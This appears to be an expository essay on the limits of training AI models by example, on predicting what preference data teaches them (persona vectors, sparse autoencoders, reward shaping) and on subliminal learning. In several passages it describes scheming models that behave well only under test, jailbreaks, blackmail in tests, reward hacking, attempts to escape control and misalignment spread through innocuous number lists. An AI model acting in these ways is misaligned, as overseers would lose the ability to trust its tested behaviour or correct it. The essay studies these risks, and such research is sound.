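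Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* how an unreachable target might look in practice. Testers find bad behaviour on some inputs, developers train it away, and new problems appear on other inputs. He thinks this could happen if the property the developers want is hard for the model to learn.

The bounds still hold in this case, but in a weaker form. Cicalese and colleagues proved a version in which the teacher aims for the best available rule, and the teaching set must contain more examples than the number of mistakes that rule makes. If the best rule gets 1 per cent of a million inputs wrong, the teacher needs more than 10,000 examples, and a successfully taught learner still makes 10,000 mistakes.

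### Examples that leave wrong rules standing

The theorems about version spaces assume that the learner fits every example, so a single contradicting example permanently eliminates a rule. But even in *Teaching a black-box learner*, neither the support vector machine trained on handwritten digits nor a small neural network trained on pictures of clothing reached 100 per cent accuracy on its full training data.

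Training a language model on an example usually makes the correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and later training can reverse the change. The learner that keeps scores behaves more like this. Ten contradictions were enough when each one halved a wrong rule's score, but if each removes only 1 per cent of the score, reaching the same threshold takes 688. An overseer with a perfect teaching set might therefore have to repeat each example hundreds of times. The overseer could not work out how many times without knowing how strongly an example changes the model, so the bound weakens by an unknown factor.

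Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's training, show that training on examples can give developers only weak control over a model's behaviour. Carlsmith points out that developers can recognise the right response to these prompts and models can give it, but developers have struggled to make models do so reliably.

### Inputs that nobody can test

The theorems also assume a fixed, finite pool of inputs that includes every case that matters. A language model's inputs are finite in principle, but with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), there are 2^1,600 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The quizzing bound grows only with the logarithm of this number, so the factor that was 21 for about a million inputs becomes 1,601. But the algorithm quizzes the learner on every input, which is impossible with 2^1,600 of them.

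The overseer has to work with a sample, so the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution. A model with an error rate of 0.001 can still get every dangerous request wrong if such requests make up less than a thousandth of the inputs.

Some inputs are too dangerous to include in any sample. To find out whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to escape human control, someone would have to give it that opportunity. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe motives. Other inputs are safe but unavailable, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer, or too slow to use often, such as tasks that take months. More capable models have dangerous options in more situations, so fewer inputs are safe to test.

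The bound is irrelevant in these cases because examples from the pool can't eliminate a rule that goes wrong only outside it. Failure is still not inevitable. Carlsmith notes that people can reasonably trust a friend who has never had the chance to betray them, and that the moon landing worked on the first attempt. But such confidence comes from understanding the friend or the spacecraft, and a teaching bound does not provide that understanding.

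### An overseer who gets the answers wrong

The bounds stop applying if even one label is wrong, because a learner that fits every example then can't adopt the target. The quizzing teacher described earlier, with 2^20 inputs, needed up to about 695 examples on average. If 1 per cent of the overseer's labels are wrong, a set of that size contains about seven errors, and the chance that it contains none is below one in a thousand.

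Quizzing can make this worse, because the teacher shows only the inputs on which the overseer and the model disagree. Suppose there are a million inputs with two possible labels, and that the overseer is wrong about 1 per cent of them and the model, independently, about 0.1 per cent. They disagree on about 11,000 inputs, and the overseer is wrong on about 10,000 of those. As the model becomes more accurate, a larger share of the overseer's corrections are wrong.

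Systematic errors change what the examples teach. Human evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A bound may still give the right number of examples needed to teach the hand to satisfy those evaluators, but it no longer gives the number needed to teach it to grasp.

The same problem arises with questions that are too hard for people. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes points out that overseers can train a model only on questions they can answer. She includes questions whose answers they can recognise as good, check through an explanation, or find by experiment, but she doubts that these cover everything a model learns from its data. On the remaining questions, a model might answer as a person would, even when it has the information to give a better answer.

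Some errors in the oversight signal are more dangerous than others. Carlsmith argues that a model rewarded for cheating on tasks will not necessarily try to seize power, though he considers the connection between bad feedback and dangerous behaviour an open question.

### Quiz answers and behaviour outside the quiz

In the theory, the learner hands over a classifier, and the same classifier is used for the quiz and every later question. Language models, however, usually choose their outputs partly at random. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand cases, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 tests, and will then misbehave about 1,000 times in a million real cases.

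In its research on neural networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) follows a strict rule never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, even a low loss on 100 random inputs is not enough to conclude that a model's average loss is low. Under ordinary statistics, however, enough correct answers to random questions do show that a model's failure rate is low, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution.

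That last condition fails if the model can recognise a test. A model that wanted power might behave well whenever it judged that its developers were watching, which alignment researchers call scheming. In teaching terms, being a test becomes a feature of the input, and the overseer can quiz the model only on inputs with that feature. The bound still gives the number of examples that would produce good behaviour under test, but that number has no bearing on behaviour elsewhere. Asking the model to report its uncertainty does not help, because it gives those reports under test too.

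### Counting the rules in a large network

The quizzing bound multiplies one factor, which depends on the inputs and the smallest teaching set, by the logarithm of the number of rules in H. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 billion bits, so its weights have 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Counting each setting as a rule,

ln |H| = 16,000,000,000 × ln 2 ≈ 11 billion

With 2^20 inputs and a teaching set of two, the other factor is 43. The bound is then about 480 billion examples, although the teacher could label every input with just over a million.

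Many settings of the weights give identical answers on the pool, so this count is too high. But 2^20 inputs still allow 2^1,048,576 different labellings. Three quarters of these get at least one of the two teaching examples wrong, so the network could produce all of those, as well as the target, and two examples would still be enough to teach it. The logarithm would then be about 727,000 and the bound about 31 million, which is about 30 times the size of the pool. This bound is still true but vacuous, and so is the one from the VC dimension. With 16 billion bits, the VC dimension could be as high as 16 billion, and the sample for an error rate of 0.001 would then be on the order of 16 trillion inputs.

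The count is misleading because it includes every rule the weights could encode, whether or not training could produce it. The proof adds up a small risk of failure for each rule the learner might return, so a rule that training never returns adds no risk. Suppose that training, whatever examples it receives, always produces one of a million rules, including the target. Those million rules are then H in the theorem, and with a 10 per cent risk of failure the bound falls from 480 billion examples to about 693. The teacher doesn't have to know which million they are, or even how many, because Cicalese and colleagues' version of the algorithm starts with a low guess at the number and raises it.

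Training's strong preference for some rules over others helps only if it favours the right ones. Barnes observes that if every husky in the training photographs is on snow, a network may learn to look for white pixels rather than for a fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. The network has the same number of parameters whichever rule it learns.

### Learners that expect a teacher

The learners discussed so far draw no conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) studies learners that assume the teacher is trying to help. Suppose a rule either rejects every input or accepts exactly one. A cautious learner must see every input that might be the exception before it concludes that the rule rejects everything. A learner that expects help needs only one negative example, because a helpful teacher would have shown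 the exception if there were one.

Conjunctions also become much easier to teach. The rule "feature 1 absent, features 2 and 5 present" took five examples to teach when there were five features in all. A learner that expects help needs only two positive examples that agree on features 1, 2 and 5 and differ on the others, because it infers that the teacher would have varied any feature that did not matter. Zilles and colleagues show that two examples are enough for any conjunction, however many features there are.

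This inference fails when nobody has chosen the examples. Two random positive examples of the same rule have a three in four chance of agreeing on feature 3, feature 4 or both, in which case the learner would mistake the coincidence for part of the rule.

Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude private codes between teacher and learner. The two could number the rules and the inputs, and agree that input 7 stands for rule 7 whatever the input's label. If there were at least as many inputs as rules, one example would then be enough to teach any rule.

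Goldman and Mathias proposed a condition in 1996 that rules this out. The teacher's examples must all be true of the target, and the learner must still arrive at the target if somebody adds more true examples. The numbering code fails this condition because somebody could add input 9 to input 7. If rules 7 and 9 give both inputs the same labels, the learner can't tell which rule the teacher meant. The two helpful inferences above meet the condition. A learner that has settled on rejecting everything won't change its answer when it sees more negative examples, and any further positive examples of the conjunction will also agree on features 1, 2 and 5.

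The condition also excludes some inferences that look fair. Suppose there are three inputs in a row, and the possible rules accept all three, the last two, only the last, or none. A cautious learner needs two examples to identify either middle rule. In one of Zilles and colleagues' models, one example is enough, because a negative label on the first input indicates "the last two" and a positive label on the third indicates "only the last". But both labels are true of both rules, so a learner given both examples can't tell which rule the teacher meant. Zilles and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which requires that reordering the inputs or the rules not change how the teaching works. Their model passes this test, but the numbering code fails it.

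Theorists still don't know how much fair cooperation between teacher and learner can reduce the number of examples needed. In recursive teaching, which satisfies the Goldman-Mathias condition, the teacher and the learner set aside the rules that are easiest to teach, then the easiest of those that remain, and so on. The examples for each rule only have to distinguish it from rules not yet set aside. *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) describes it as an open question whether the number of examples always stays within a constant multiple of the VC dimension. The best proven bound grows with the square of the VC dimension.

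A pretrained language model probably falls between a cautious learner and a colluding one. Zhu and colleagues count deep neural networks among the learners that do not anticipate a teacher, because the training procedure treats a carefully chosen example like any other. But pretraining on human writing gives the model a language it shares with its overseer and many patterns in how people choose examples. A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit. A 100-token comment, with the vocabulary above, could in principle carry 1,600 bits, although ordinary prose carries far fewer. *Intentional design*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own approach, makes a similar case for feedback in words and argues that pretraining has already formed most of a model's internal structure.

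This common language is not a coding trick like the numbered inputs, because nobody designed it for a particular teaching task, but it may not meet the Goldman-Mathias condition either. An overseer might convey a general rule about honesty with five varied examples, then add fifty true examples that all concern cooking, and the model might infer that the rule applies only to cooking. The lower bounds for cautious learners can therefore be too pessimistic for a pretrained model, while the upper bounds do not rule out inferences that nobody intended.

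### When the overseer could edit the model

At the opposite extreme, the overseer understands everything the model is doing. A participant in the forum discussion *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggested that training the model by gradient descent would then amount to programming it by hand through a long series of nudges. The overseer could probably program it more efficiently by changing the relevant part directly.

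The overseer would then need no teaching examples, but would still have had to understand the model. The hypothetical AI under discussion proves theorems by reasoning similar to that of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. To understand it, people might have to disentangle opaque algorithms and develop a new theory of how to reason under uncertainty about logical facts. Counting examples would not measure this research, which replaces the work of labelling.

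At one minute each, the 1,048,576 judgements in the earlier example would take one person about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. Research that made those judgements unnecessary would save time overall if it took less time than that, or if its results could be reused for many rules or models. A threshold that takes ten judgements to find would take only ten minutes, so almost no research would be worthwhile.

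Researchers can already edit a model they don't fully understand by strengthening or weakening a feature as the model runs, erasing a concept from its activations, or changing selected weights. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a medical case in which a model favours a worst-case diagnosis. Its features for infection are strongly active, while those for air travel and jet lag, which point to a more likely explanation, are inactive. An automated system could correct similar answers by adjusting the relevant features. But each editing method has different side effects, according to the agenda, so an overseer has to check the edited model's answers on other cases, which uses some of the judgements the edit was meant to save.

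Researchers who completely understood a network might not even need to run it on the task. Barnes discusses a proposal called microscope AI, in which researchers extract what a network has learned and use that knowledge themselves.

### Better feedback or access to the inside

Alignment researchers disagree about how much effort to put into studying a model's behaviour and how much into reading or changing its motives directly. One argument for studying behaviour is that the methods already exist. Carlsmith points out that people learn to predict one another almost entirely from behaviour, with far fewer chances to experiment than AI developers have. Developers can run a model on a huge range of safe inputs, at computer speed and often at low cost. If it blackmails someone in a test, they can vary the scenario to find out which details matter, then see how changes in training affect the result.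 Other AI systems can do much of this work. Carlsmith thinks developers might come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to refuse a chance to take over the world.

Reading motives from a network's internals is much further from practical use. Carlsmith thinks current interpretability methods are far from ruling out that researchers have missed something important. Some limits may also be permanent, if very capable systems rely on concepts that people can't understand.

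The argument for internal access is that testing a model's behaviour cannot answer some questions about it. Carlsmith accepts this too, and considers deliberate deception the hardest part of the problem, because a competent schemer behaves like a trustworthy model on every input that developers can safely test. He also worries that people may become unable to judge very capable systems by their outputs, though he regards this as an open question. The more this happens, the more overseers would have to rely on evidence about how the systems produced those outputs.

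Each side is right about different assumptions of the theorems. Better feedback reduces labelling errors and can strengthen behaviour that training has only weakly established. It helps much less with inputs that nobody can test or with a model that can recognise tests. In those cases an overseer needs other evidence.

That evidence need not include a complete account of the model's motives. In the threshold construction, ruling out most of the candidate features brought nearly all the savings. Similarly, an overseer who could establish that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested could rely on quiz answers again, at least for inputs similar to those in the quiz. But the overseer would have to show that this dependence is absent everywhere in the network, which is harder than finding one example of it. Carlsmith thinks interpretability is still far from providing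 that kind of assurance.

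## Predicting what preference data will teach a language model

An overseer who can't establish what drives a model may still be able to use its internals for the more modest task of predicting, before training, what a dataset will teach the model. Researchers have tried this with preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use hundreds of thousands of these pairs to shape how a language model behaves.

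### One reward for many qualities

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer questions. A reward r(x, y) scores the response y to the prompt x, and training looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. The weight β sets the penalty for moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives the response, and π\* is its probability under the optimal trained model. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 1 higher than the other's. Training makes the higher-reward response about 7.4 times as likely as the other if β is 0.5, but only about 1.6 times as likely if β is 2.

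Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model, and these relative changes serve as the reward.

People usually want several things from a response, such as accuracy, safety and a pleasant tone, but the reward is a single number. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward as a sum of scores, one for each concept, assuming the concepts are statistically independent. Some of these concepts may be qualities that nobody meant to reward.

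For example, suppose every chosen response is one unit more accurate than the rejected one and also contains one more unit of bold text. A reward of 2 for accuracy and nothing for bold text fits the labels as well as a reward of 1 for each. If the model learns the second reward and β is 1, then between two equally accurate answers, training multiplies the odds of the one with an extra unit of bold text by 2.7. More pairs of the same kind won't distinguish the two rewards, because both fit all of them. The overseer has to notice that chosen and rejected responses differ in their use of bold text and decide whether the model should learn from that difference.

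### Measuring a trait before training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a way to make such predictions for character traits. The overseer supplies a trait's name and a short description. A program then generates prompts that lead the model to show the trait and others that lead it to show the opposite. The persona vector, a feature direction for that trait, is the model's average activation while it shows the trait minus its average while it does not.

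The researchers worked with two open models, Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. To check that a persona vector affects behaviour, they added it to a model's activations as the model wrote, a technique called steering. With the evil vector, the model began to describe unethical acts, and with the sycophancy vector, it flattered the user.

The prediction uses the projection difference, which is how much further a training response lies along the persona vector than the model's own response to the same prompt before training. If the training response scores 5 for sycophancy and the model's own scores 2, the difference is 3, and training on the example should make the model more sycophantic. If both score 5, the difference is 0, and training on the example should not make the model more sycophantic, even though the training response is sycophantic. The same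 example can therefore have different projection differences for different models, which is necessary for predicting its effect on a particular model.

Anthropic tested this on datasets designed to produce unwanted traits, sometimes indirectly. For instance, training on wrong answers to math problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. The company reports that projection differences predicted well which datasets would produce which traits.

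The researchers also scored a collection of a million real conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the lowest-scoring ones typically showed less. This pattern remained after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Among the samples that such a judge missed were requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up. (Some training data changes a model with no visible trace of the effect in the text at all.)

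The overseer here describes a trait once instead of judging a million conversations, but has to think of the trait first. A vector for sycophancy doesn't show whether the data will teach the model to use bold text.

Anthropic also used the vectors to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait, such as evil. In preventative steering, developers add the trait's vector during training and remove it afterwards. The model can then fit the training data without becoming more evil, because the added vector already shifts it in that direction. This limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Steering against the trait after training also worked, but made the model less capable.

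### When these directions form and where they fail

A prediction made from a trait's vector before preference training is useful only if the vector still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four traits through 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from these early versions could still steer the finished assistant.

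The vectors changed direction during training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, after about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humour had barely any effect even at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

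Preference training seems to weaken some traits without erasing their directions. In OLMo-3, steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly at the DPO stage. So an overseer who extracts a vector just before DPO can expect it to remain meaningful afterwards, but not to steer as strongly.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two models to find the method's limits. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly without steering, steerable if the vector could bring it out, and intractable if the method gave no usable result. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, and the researchers could not extract a vector for the remaining trait, evil.

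That failure shows that extraction depends on the model producing examples of bad behavior, which gpt-oss-20b refused to do. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a version fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added it to the original model, its responses averaged up to 62 out of 100 for evil. An overseer may therefore need a less safe version of a model to measure the traits that matter most.

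Vectors can also interfere with each other. When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, both traits weakened by more than 20 points in 40 of the 171 pairs. All 40 pairs combined two steerable traits. This is a reason to doubt that the effects of several traits simply add up, although results about steering don't show that predictions about training fail in the same cases.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

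Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of a list of traits so that they could find lessons nobody had thought to look for. The autoencoder, like those in Gemma Scope, describes activations with a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features track recognisable concepts. It had about 65,000 features, with about 128 of them active on a typical token. On the preference data it captured 83 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, so the method missed whatever the other 17 per cent encoded.

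Individual features can be too narrow to be useful. For example, bold text in a web page and bold text in a scientific manuscript may activate different features. The researchers therefore grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave them 814 clusters.

They applied these to Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs, and to Llama-3.1-8B, which they had first trained on example answers. Their dataset-wide view works as follows:

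1. Record which features appear in each response.
2. Sort the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, ignoring whether a feature appears in the chosen or the rejected response.
3. For every pair, give each feature +1 if it appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these numbers over each feature cluster.
4. Compare the average within each group of pairs with the average in the rest of the dataset.

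Suppose a cluster has ten features, and in one pair six of them appear only in the chosen response and one appears only in the rejected response. The pair scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. If pairs average 0.5 within a group and 0.1 elsewhere, the labels in that group favour the concept by an extra 0.4. Subtracting the 0.1 matters because chosen responses may be longer, which would make all kinds of features more common in them.

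The second step prevents a circular result. Two pairs about violence may belong in the same group even if the refusal is the chosen response in one and the rejected response in the other. The researchers can then test which side the labels usually favour. If they had grouped the pairs by what the labels favoured, they would have been certain to find a pattern.

The 814 clusters and 512 groups form more than 400,000 combinations, and some of them will look striking by chance. Bhalla and colleagues kept a combination only if its effect had the same sign in both halves of the data. A random effect would pass that check half the time, so they also ranked the combinations by the smaller of the two effects.

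The prompt-specific view groups features that appear in prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts express a given group most strongly, and measures how the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs differ. An overseer can use it to tell whether the data rewards refusals of dangerous requests or refusals of ordinary requests for advice, which a dataset-wide count of refusals would mix together.

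### How well the predictions held

The researchers then trained the model on Dolci and compared its responses before and after. In the dataset-wide view, the predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). In the prompt-specific view, they accounted for 58 per cent.

These results are strong for a method that needs no training run, but the test was favourable to it. The prompts came from Dolci, and the same sparse autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome. The results therefore show that an overseer can predict how a model will change on familiar prompts, in terms of concepts the autoencoder can represent.

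Effects in rare contexts are harder to predict because each context has little data. A typical prompt group made up about 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or about 260 pairs. That may be too few to change the model's behaviour noticeably, even if all of them favour the same concept. Their effect also depends on what the model learns from the other 99.9 per cent. A few hundred flattering answers about physics may have little effect if the rest of the data teaches the model to correct its users, but may have more effect than those pairs alone would suggest if the rest also rewards flattery.

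Even so, the prompt-specific view revealed several odd lessons. On physics questions, the labels favoured responses that praised the user's confusion as a sign of deep thinking. Other pairs rewarded fan fiction with questionable content, links to resources on sensitive subjects, and details of well-known AI benchmarks. After preference training, the model could name the benchmark a question came from 25 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. Its answers to 100 prompts on sensitive subjects contained 412 web addresses, up from 37, and almost all of those the researchers checked were made up.

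The most serious finding from the dataset-wide view was that Dolci contained many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. This predicted the rise in harmful responses on safety tests, from 15.7 to 21.7 per cent, after preference training. The same training made the model more helpful with harmless requests and raised its average accuracy on other benchmarks from 40.4 to 43.4 per cent. An overseer who looked only at those improvements would have missed the increase in harmful responses.

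### Four ways to block a lesson

An overseer who knows that the data teaches something unwanted has alternatives to relabelling every pair. Bhalla and colleagues compared four kinds of intervention, all meant to account for the unwanted concept in some other way so that the model doesn't have to learn it.

- **Filtering** removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that express the concept.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.
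- **Activation steering** adds the concept's direction during training, as in Anthropic's preventative steering. (A related method, concept ablation, removes the direction instead.)
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model.

Reward shaping shows the principle most clearly. The researchers changed the DPO loss for each pair to

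−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Δ is how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen response, s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept's scores in the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is the strength of the correction. At the start of training Δ is 0. If the added term is 2, because the chosen response contains much more of the unwanted concept, the pair pulls on the model only about a quarter as hard as before. If the term is −2, the pair pulls about 1.8 times as hard. The same formula can therefore suppress a concept or strengthen it. The scores come from a frozen copy of the starting model, and all the original labels stay in use. (Using a model's features as the main reward is a further step.)

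The researchers first tried all four methods on traits they had planted, including cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 5 per cent of the example answers and replaced about 5 per cent of the preference pairs, 13,680 in all, with pairs that favoured the trait. Afterwards the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, though removing tokens was less reliable for a diffuse trait such as overconfidence, which is not tied to particular words. This tested only suppression, because the researchers already knew which traits they had planted.

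Formatting habits were a more realistic test because they came from Dolci itself, and a text search could measure them exactly. The researchers targeted bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes one at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, and mostly preserved accuracy. But targeting one habit often reduced the others. A linear probe trained to detect bold text, for instance, behaved more like a general formatting detector. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more selective but removed less of the habit, probably because several features together represent bold text.

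For unsafe compliance, the researchers used a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on safety tests. The last three columns give the best result the researchers obtained with each method, which makes all three methods look somewhat better than they are. The largest model was trained on a different preference dataset.

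| Model | Before preference training | After | With steering | With filtering | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in every model, but it also made most of them more cautious. The Llama model complied with 84 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent after ordinary preference training. Filtering, which dropped 5 per cent of the pairs, was less effective against harmful requests, but the Llama model still complied with 96 per cent of harmless ones. An overseer who wants to avoid needless refusals might reasonably prefer filtering.

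Steering worked poorly in the largest model when the researchers applied it to the chosen responses. Afterwards, the refusal direction had less influence on the model's behaviour, and they suspect that training had bypassed the intervention. When they steered the rejected responses instead, its harmful responses fell to 8.8 per cent.

In a follow-up analysis, Bhalla and colleagues used only 800 prompts, labelled as harmful or harmless, to estimate refusal directions. A program can then use such a direction to score both responses in all 260,000 pairs, so nobody has to judge them again.

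None of these interventions worked well on the four rare behaviours. The best ones reduced all four on average, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan fiction examples hardly changed the model's tendency to write such stories, probably because it had already seen many more of them earlier in training. The model was also highly sycophantic before preference training, and the preference data contained too little about sycophancy to correct it. Reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly its earlier level, but a stronger correction reduced accuracy without lowering sycophancy further.

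### Whether prompting does as well

Inoculation prompting requires no access to a model's internals, which raises the question of whether an overseer needs any. Two teams developed the technique independently, in separate 2025 papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues found that adding a single system prompt to the training data reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues used the technique to reduce flattery, toxicity and attempts to game the training task, with limited harm to what the model was supposed to learn.

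Wichers and colleagues also found that the best instructions tend to be those that best bring out the bad behaviour in the starting model. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' account. An instruction to be sycophantic makes sycophantic responses more likely before training, so the model has less to learn from them. If the model ignores the instruction, it has as much to learn as it would without one.

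Prompting did about as well as the methods that use internals on the planted traits, but it was less consistent than token filtering and reward shaping on formatting. Bhalla and colleagues could not get consistent improvements from prompting on unsafe compliance, and often got none, so they left it out of the comparison. Prompting alone therefore works less well in the case that matters most for safety, at least with the prompts they tried.

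Steering requires access to the model's internals because developers have to change the activations. Filtering and reward shaping need only a score for the concept, which doesn't have to come from the internals. In the formatting experiments, simple text patterns were enough to filter whole examples, and reward shaping can use a measure as simple as response length. A text classifier that recognises refusals might have worked as well as the refusal direction, but the safety comparison did not include one.

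Zeng and colleagues' results give the objection some further support. They used 20 to 40 prompts, without any steering, to predict whether a trait was natural, steerable or intractable. Their predictions matched the full procedure, which took about 13 hours of GPU time per trait, on 92.5 per cent of traits in one model and 88.5 per cent in the other. Part of this agreement follows from the definitions, though, since a trait counts as natural only if the unsteered model already shows it strongly.

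The better argument for looking inside the model is that an overseer can't write an inoculation prompt or a text filter for a lesson that nobody has noticed. Anthropic used vectors to find influential samples that a language model had missed, and Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the flattering physics answers. No one has yet tested whether a strong language model would have predicted the changes equally well if asked to read the pairs and list what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses.

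### Keeping half the data

Knowing a model's features might also reduce the number of examples needed to train it. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary example answers instead of preference pairs, using a method they call interpretability-guided data selection.

They first looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on most samples of a task (for example, 80 per cent or more). They then doubled each feature's contribution to the model's activations and measured whether performance on the task improved. Finally, they ranked the training examples by how strongly each one activated the most helpful feature, and trained on the top half.

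The table shows results on 500 mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. Every column after the second uses half of a pool of 93,700 examples. Three of the comparison methods select, respectively, examples with a low loss, examples that are difficult to follow, and a diverse mixture.

| Model | All the data | Random | Low loss | Difficult | Diverse | By feature |
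|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 24.6 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 61.1 |

Selection by feature beat every other selection method, as well as training on all the data. Its gain over the full dataset was 5.6 points for Gemma and 0.8 points (four problems out of 500) for Llama. On summarising and translation, the gain was between 0.2 and 3.4 per cent.

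Shi and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the quality of the sparse autoencoders. Gemma had the best ones, while their own for Qwen3 covered only some of the model's layers. The choice of features also matters. When they ranked the examples by five features instead of one, Gemma's score fell to 31.8, slightly below the result with all the data. Its score fell to 33.0 when they skipped the test of whether a feature helps.

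Every example in these experiments already had an answer, so the method saved training time but no judgements. It could save judgements where the score depends only on activations at the end of the prompt, because the overseer could then rank the prompts first and write answers for only the best half. Selecting examples by their loss doesn't allow this, because calculating the loss requires the answers. The overseer would still need some answered examples to find the helpful feature, and the researchers used 500 for summarising and translation.

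## Training data whose effect depends on which model reads it

Methods for predicting what preference data will teach a model look for features in the responses, such as flattery or bold text. But some data can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the text, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers tell a language model, called the teacher, to love owls, then have it continue short lists of random-looking numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A second copy of the model, called the student, doesn't receive the instruction. It trains on the remaining lists, and afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal. The overseer is a third party who decides whether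 the student should train on the data.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with cats as the preferred animal. The model chose cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers before training, 2.9 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and 91.1 per cent after training on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats.

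According to *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues have suggested how lists of numbers can carry a preference. At some points in a list, several continuations are about equally likely, and the teacher's instruction affects which one the teacher picks. A reader can't interpret any one of these choices, but the student trains on thousands of them. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

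Harmful traits can spread this way too. Researchers have transmitted general misalignment through unrelated data, although Morgulis and Hewitt describe those effects as modest.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. A smaller experiment tested the effect of starting weights, using a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student trains only on random noise, learning to copy the teacher's extra outputs. In Li and colleagues' version, a student that started from the same weights as the teacher recognised 75.2 per cent of digits, compared with 9.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, for one that started from different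 weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its main step. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the unrelated inputs then change by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step towards matching those outputs, its weights change by

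δ = αJᵀJΔ

where α is the step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = α|JΔ|²

This can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a square. So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's training left the unrelated outputs unchanged.

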